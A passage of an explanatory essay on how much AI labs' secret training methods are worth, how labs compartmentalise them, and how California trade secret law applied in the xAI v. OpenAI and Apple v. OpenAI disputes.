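Compute mattered far more than methods at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences to it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, used roughly 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best of the first, which makes a 7.5-fold gain small by comparison.

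Secrets still have value to a leading lab. The 5,000-fold difference built up over about two years, and leading rivals in any one year are much closer together. Between two labs with similar budgets, a method that doubles compute efficiency could decide who is ahead. Labs also need some know-how to use their compute at all, such as how to keep a very large training run from failing. In the regression, the benefit of that know-how would appear as an effect of compute.

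Companies differed by a factor of up to 61 in how efficiently they turned compute into performance, but that figure compares small developers with companies that make unusually efficient small models, mainly Nvidia and Microsoft. DeepSeek's estimated advantage over small developers was only 2.3 times. OpenAI's was about ten times, but the margin of error is so wide that it may have had no advantage, and the estimates for Anthropic and xAI are no more certain. These advantages also reflect good data, skilled engineering and the use of larger models as teachers, so a rival that learned a company's algorithms would get only part of the benefit. Even within a single company, models near the top of the range were 41 times more efficient than models near the bottom, so having a secret method evidently doesn't guarantee an efficient model.

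The data are also less useful for judging leaks today because they end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which came from one of the most valuable secrets of recent years. For closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on estimates of compute.

The 7.5-fold gain can give a rough value for a lead measured in months. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 19.5 months apart. If progress ran at a steady rate between them, a lead of m months would be equivalent to having 7.5^(m/19.5) times as much compute. That is about 1.9 times for six months and 3.5 times for twelve. A rival would then need to spend about $190 million to match a $100 million training run by a lab six months ahead.

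The steady rate is an assumption, and the study's estimates don't support it very well because they show the whole gain between the first and second periods and none after that. The formula also gives the value of everything a lab learned in those months, so a single leaked method would usually be worth less. A group of recruits like Meta's might bring more of the total.

The twelve-month figure is nonetheless close to Aschenbrenner's threefold a year. On this formula, his tenfold advantage would require a lead of about 22 months, and his hundredfold advantage nearly four years. He and his critics can therefore agree on how fast methods improve but disagree about what secrecy is worth, which depends on how long a lead would last if nobody talked. The o1 case suggests under two years, because OpenAI had about ten months before release and competitors needed some months more.

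A lab that learns a secret still needs time to use it. Epoch AI points out that a new training run might take three months, during which the leader makes further progress. It also notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more compute on experiments than on their final runs. They wouldn't need so many experiments if they could simply copy what works. Leading labs also learn from smaller ones. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copied methods can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

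### Guarding methods inside a lab

A lab can keep its model weights on a few well-protected servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine its methods this way because they exist in code, documents, chat messages, whiteboards and people's memories. The most valuable methods aren't necessarily the hardest to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which is compact enough to explain in conversation. A stolen method can also be more useful than stolen weights because it can improve every later model, though the thief needs chips, data and engineers to train a model and benefit from it.

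Their study sets out five cumulative security levels, each with measures meant to stop a more capable attacker. Many of the measures concern networks and devices, but the rules for staff and conversation also become stricter at each level.

| Level | Attacker the lab wants to stop | Examples of rules for staff and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur spending up to $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that expressly cover methods |
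| 2 | A professional hacker spending up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need the work; security training; formal exit procedures |
| 3 | A criminal group spending up to $1 million, or an insider | Separate compartments with codewords; background screening; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state, up to $10 million | Approval for foreign travel; reporting of relationships; review of publications; soundproof rooms |
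| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, up to $1 billion | Government-style clearance; no discussion outside secure areas; no remote work; possibly living on site |

The main tool is the compartment, a group of people and systems that keeps one set of secrets to itself by default. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a new training recipe responds to different kinds of text. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the recipe's team sends her a summary that answers her question. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe prepares the summary, and software logs the transfer and flags anything unusual. At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and she receives the summary on a storage device that two people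 must handle together.

Compartments also limit what a departing researcher can take. If Dr Chen joined a competitor, she could describe her own work and the summary but not the recipe. The people who wrote the recipe could still leave with it in their heads. Former employees were among the few vulnerabilities that the experts thought even the weakest attacker could exploit, partly because people may not realise that something they know is secret. Aschenbrenner's list of defences against a determined state includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", but section 16600 would largely prevent a Californian employer from imposing such limits by contract.

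His hope of confining the details to a few dozen people may also be optimistic. Researchers often need broad access to a training method to use and improve it, and engineers need to know enough to run it. Barriers between groups also make it less likely that someone in one group will spot the answer to another's problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at the first two security levels and noticeable constraints at the third, while the top two would probably change how a lab works altogether. Their experts broadly agreed that strong security was burdensome but disagreed about when it was worth it.

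A measure that slows research by 10 per cent may hurt a lab that adopts it alone, but Aschenbrenner argues that the United States would gain if every lab adopted it, because progress at 90 per cent of full speed is better than progress that rivals steal at once. A 10 per cent slowdown means losing about five weeks of progress a year. That is well worth it if rivals would otherwise learn everything immediately. If they already take most of a year to learn a method like o1's, stricter rules are worthwhile only if they delay rivals by at least another five weeks.

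## What trade secret law can and cannot stop

If Maria's old lab suspects that she has passed on its methods, it can sue her, her new employer or both. It can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which has similar definitions. Under either law, the lab has to identify the secret and show that it took reasonable steps to protect it and that someone misappropriated it. To win against the new employer, the lab also has to connect that company to the misappropriation, which often means proving that the company used the secret.

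### The steps of a claim

Under California's trade secret act, a company must describe its secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand the other side's documents. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* quotes a court's explanation that this stops employers "from using trade secret law as a weapon against employee mobility". "Our reinforcement learning methods" would be too vague, so a lab has to name the setting or recipe, usually in a sealed filing. Competitors must also not already know the secret, so once DeepSeek had published its method for training R1, no other lab could claim the published parts as its own.

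Large labs can usually show that they took reasonable steps to protect their secrets, because they use confidentiality agreements, restrict who can read model code, and monitor downloads. A lab that let every employee read every training recipe would have a weaker case.

Misappropriation means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. Improper means include theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not independent invention, so a competitor that finds the same setting through its own experiments has not misappropriated the secret.

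The new employer can be liable if it induced the theft, or if it acquired or used the secret when it knew or had reason to know that the secret was stolen. It may also have to pay if an employee like Maria uses a stolen secret in her new job at least partly for its benefit, even if it had forbidden her to.

A court can award damages or order people to stop using the secret. But under the federal act, an injunction cannot stop someone from taking a job. Any conditions it puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". It also cannot conflict with state laws that protect the freedom to work, such as section 16600.

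### Why California does not assume that people will tell

Some other states have let employers go further. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats, the maker of Gatorade, for about five months. The court accepted that he would inevitably draw on PepsiCo's plans, so the company did not have to show that he had taken documents.

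A California appeals court rejected this doctrine of inevitable disclosure in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). A sales executive had moved from one lock maker to another, and the court reasoned that an order based on what he knew would be "an injunction restricting employment", in effect a non-compete he had never signed. Employers have tried to revive the idea under other names. IPWatchdog describes a 2012 case in which a company hired a clinical psychologist to testify that a former vice president's brain "cannot do anything but use" the company's information. The judge excluded the testimony as irrelevant.

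The court in *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020) applied similar reasoning to engineers. Apple had considered buying Hooked, a small start-up, but hired some of its staff instead. The court held that possessing information is not enough to show that someone acquired it improperly, and that some element of wrongdoing is required. Engineers may therefore use their skill and experience to build a similar product quickly at a new company.

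The table applies these rules to four things Maria might do.

| What Maria does | Is it a trade secret? | Who has misappropriated it? | How far a claim would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies source code to her own laptop before leaving | Almost certainly | Maria | Strong against her; weak against the new lab unless it sought the code or someone used it there |
| Remembers an exact training setting and uses it in her new job | Yes, if it is unpublished and valuable | Maria, and the new lab may be liable for her | Good in law, but the old lab will rarely have evidence |
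| Recognises from an error curve that a run will recover | No, this is general skill | Nobody | Fails at the first step |
| Tells a friend at a third lab that an unpublished method works | Probably, if the remark is specific | Maria; the friend too, if he knowingly uses it | Good in law against Maria, but there is probably no record of the remark |

The federal definition of a trade secret covers information "whether tangible or intangible", so a secret that Maria carries in her head is still protected. But her old lab can't keep her from taking the new job just because she might use it.

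The law on negative know-how is less settled. California adopted a model law whose official commentary accepts that proof that a process will not work can be a trade secret. But a court can hardly order Maria to repeat a failed experiment, and her advice to drop an idea may be no more than good judgement. The law is also unsettled on whether someone who merely listens to a secret has "acquired" it, which became important in the best-known AI case so far.

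### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025 eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nearly all of them for OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI under the federal act, alleging that it had hired them to get the secrets behind xAI's model, Grok. OpenAI asked the judge, Rita Lin, to dismiss the case before the two sides exchanged evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a claim, so Lin's rulings do not establish that anyone stole anything.

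Lin went through the eight people one by one in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), a tentative ruling of 30 January. Xuechen Li had allegedly downloaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, but he never worked there. Jimmy Fraiture had allegedly copied source code to his own device a day after accepting OpenAI's offer. He started work there about a month later, but xAI had no facts suggesting that he used the code after he arrived. xAI alleged that two others had shared its information with an unnamed third party, that one had tried and failed to access its information, and that a finance executive had been hostile when asked to sign a certificate on leaving. It alleged nothing specific about the last two.

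xAI also pointed to the recruiter's use of the encrypted messaging app Signal, and to a cheerful "nw!" that the recruiter sent Li at around the time of one of the downloads. Lin did not think this showed that OpenAI had encouraged a theft.

She dismissed the case on 24 February but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI then asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin refused in March because xAI should have investigated before it sued.

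The new complaint focused on a job interview in which OpenAI allegedly asked Li, who worked on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, to present a past project to its specialists in the subject. xAI said his slides covered its training recipes, the problems it had encountered and which methods had worked best. OpenAI had already denied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the presentation took place.

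On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case for good in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*). She reasoned that asking candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring and does not by itself encourage them to reveal secrets. If it did, every employer that asked would risk a lawsuit. xAI had alleged only that OpenAI asked for the technical aspects of a project, not that it asked for "proprietary methods".

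The first slide was allegedly labeled "confidential material", but Lin found that this was not enough to show that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing xAI's trade secrets. Li might have used the slides as notes without showing them, and the engineers might have thought the label referred to his confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. Even if they understood that the information was xAI's, they might have thought it was sensitive but not a trade secret. Lin contrasted this with a case in which a company had allegedly received a report marked "Internal Only" and bearing the name of the company that owned it.

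Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known. Li's talk would at most have given OpenAI the secrets, and Lin read "acquisition" as requiring active conduct, not just passive receipt. A lab could therefore hear a competitor's secret in an interview without being liable, if it had not sought the secret and did not use it. Lin's reading of "acquisition" is the most contestable part of the ruling. xAI had cited a federal appeals decision that defined acquiring something as coming into possession of it. Lin answered that the decision concerned Idaho's statute and did not address the difference between active and passive conduct.

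xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July. The same day OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. No decision on either has been reported.

### The separate case against Li

xAI had sued Li himself in August 2025, a month before it sued OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breach of contract, misappropriation, unlawful access to computer data and fraud. It alleged that Li had resigned three days after selling about $7 million of company shares, and that he had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports.

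This suit had more effect. On 2 September the court temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. But because Li never started work, xAI couldn't argue that he had used its secrets there. The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out this trade-off in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Federal theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count. Judge Lin ruled that Li must give evidence in the civil case but could invoke his constitutional right against self-incrimination question by question. By June 2026 he had used it to avoid saying whether he had shared any secrets with OpenAI. Lin's dismissal of the OpenAI case did not decide whether Li is liable.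 She had written in February that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees".

### How to prove that a model was trained with a stolen method

xAI lost before it had to prove that OpenAI had used anything. In an ordinary case the signs of use may be visible from outside. If a salesman takes a customer list, his new employer starts calling the customers. In a software case that Beck Reed Riden cites, the defendant's program had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's, which suggested that someone had copied the code.

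Courts have also inferred that a company used stolen trade secrets from how quickly it developed its technology. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a company founded by a former WeRide executive demonstrated advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after his last day. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The new company had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the stolen code would have required it to be. The judge granted a preliminary injunction.

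Catching up quickly is weaker evidence of copying between leading AI labs, because several of them released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A setting that an employee remembers from a previous job is also unlikely to leave a trace in a model's answers as recognisable as a copied bug.

Evidence of a stolen training method should be in the training code, experiment logs and messages, which people can read. This makes it less important that, as Beck Reed Riden stresses, even the companies that build these models don't fully understand how they work. A lab that found a setting by itself would normally have a series of trial runs on either side of the right value. If its logs show that it went straight to a competitor's exact number, it would need to explain why, though a good researcher can also guess well. Negative know-how, or knowledge of what doesn't work, would be harder to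 trace because a lab uses it by skipping experiments.

The old lab can see those records only after persuading a judge that misappropriation is plausible, but the best evidence for that may be in the same records. Lin's refusal to pause the case left xAI with this problem. It is the strongest reason to worry that, in practice, trade secret law doesn't protect secrets that employees carry in memory.

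### Copied files and wiped devices

Trade secret claims do succeed when employees leave evidence behind. In *Mattson v. Applied Materials* (2023), an engineer had emailed himself confidential documents before leaving one chip equipment maker for another. According to IPWatchdog, the evidence also included false statements in two exit interviews, emails deleted after the lawsuit began, and company phones wiped by seventeen departing employees. The Court of Appeal upheld a preliminary injunction against both the engineer and his new employer.

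A year later, in *Applied Medical v. Jarrells*, the same court upheld a permanent injunction. The departing employee had put documents in a folder named "Good Stuff", loaded it onto his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. The jury found him and the new employer liable.

In both cases the owners could show what somebody had taken, and in *Jarrells* the files had reached the new employer's machine. The law is therefore easier to enforce against people who copy files than against people who remember what they learned.

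### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far such evidence can be used against a large AI company. Apple also sued OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. The case concerns hardware rather than model training, since OpenAI is developing a personal device. All the defendants deny the claims.

Liu joined OpenAI in January 2026. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) reports Apple's allegations that he kept a work laptop, found that a bug still let him into Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. He allegedly wrote "LOL" to a friend who still worked at Apple, and Apple alleges that she kept passing him secrets until she joined OpenAI herself.

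Apple alleges that Tan, who had overseen product design for the iPhone, used Apple's project codenames in job interviews to draw out information and asked candidates to bring designs and prototypes for a kind of show and tell. One candidate allegedly replied that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office". If Apple proves this, OpenAI will find it much harder to rely on Lin's reasoning about Li, because asking for a competitor's prototype is active conduct and an interviewer who used to work at Apple would know whose it was.

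OpenAI has hired about 400 people from Apple. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that hiring them is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if they took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them. OpenAI has since vowed not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple, and Apple has accused it of destroying evidence, according to headlines in The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). If OpenAI keeps its promise, Apple's documents will be protected without anyone losing a job.

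In counterclaims filed on 27 November, OpenAI alleges that a former Apple employee worked at OpenAI for six months, sent dozens of confidential documents to his personal account and went back to Apple. *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's further claim that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in their personal iCloud accounts, then uses those files to accuse them of theft when they leave. Apple denies using the rehired employee to get OpenAI's secrets and calls the counterclaims a distraction.

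### Lawsuits as non-competes by another name

OpenAI also says that Apple wants to frighten other employees out of leaving. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly accused xAI of suing to discourage staff from joining a competitor. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is older than either case. An employer that can't enforce a non-compete can still sue, and a researcher who expects a lawsuit may decide to stay.

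California courts have sometimes made employers pay for suing on suspicion. FLIR Systems, which makes thermal cameras, sued two former officers who planned a competing business that still had no money, staff or product. FLIR's chief executive testified that the company couldn't tolerate the competitive threat. In 2009 the Court of Appeal upheld an order for FLIR to pay about $1.6 million of the officers' legal fees. IPWatchdog cites two more published cases of this kind.

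A court can grant these awards only if the company had no reasonable basis for its claim and acted in bad faith. Judges rarely find bad faith under the federal act, and the federal appeals court that covers California has reversed an award for lack of evidence of an improper motive. Even when a defendant recovers its costs, the money comes after months or years of litigation. OpenAI can cover more than $1 million in legal bills for a case that ended before either side exchanged evidence, but most researchers would struggle to pay that much without an employer's help.

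Making it easier to sue over remembered secrets would increase this pressure on people who have taken nothing. If Lin had let xAI search OpenAI's records because eight people left around the same time, xAI might have found a stolen recipe. But any lab that lost a team to a competitor could then have demanded the same search, and its remaining staff would have had to consider that before taking another job.
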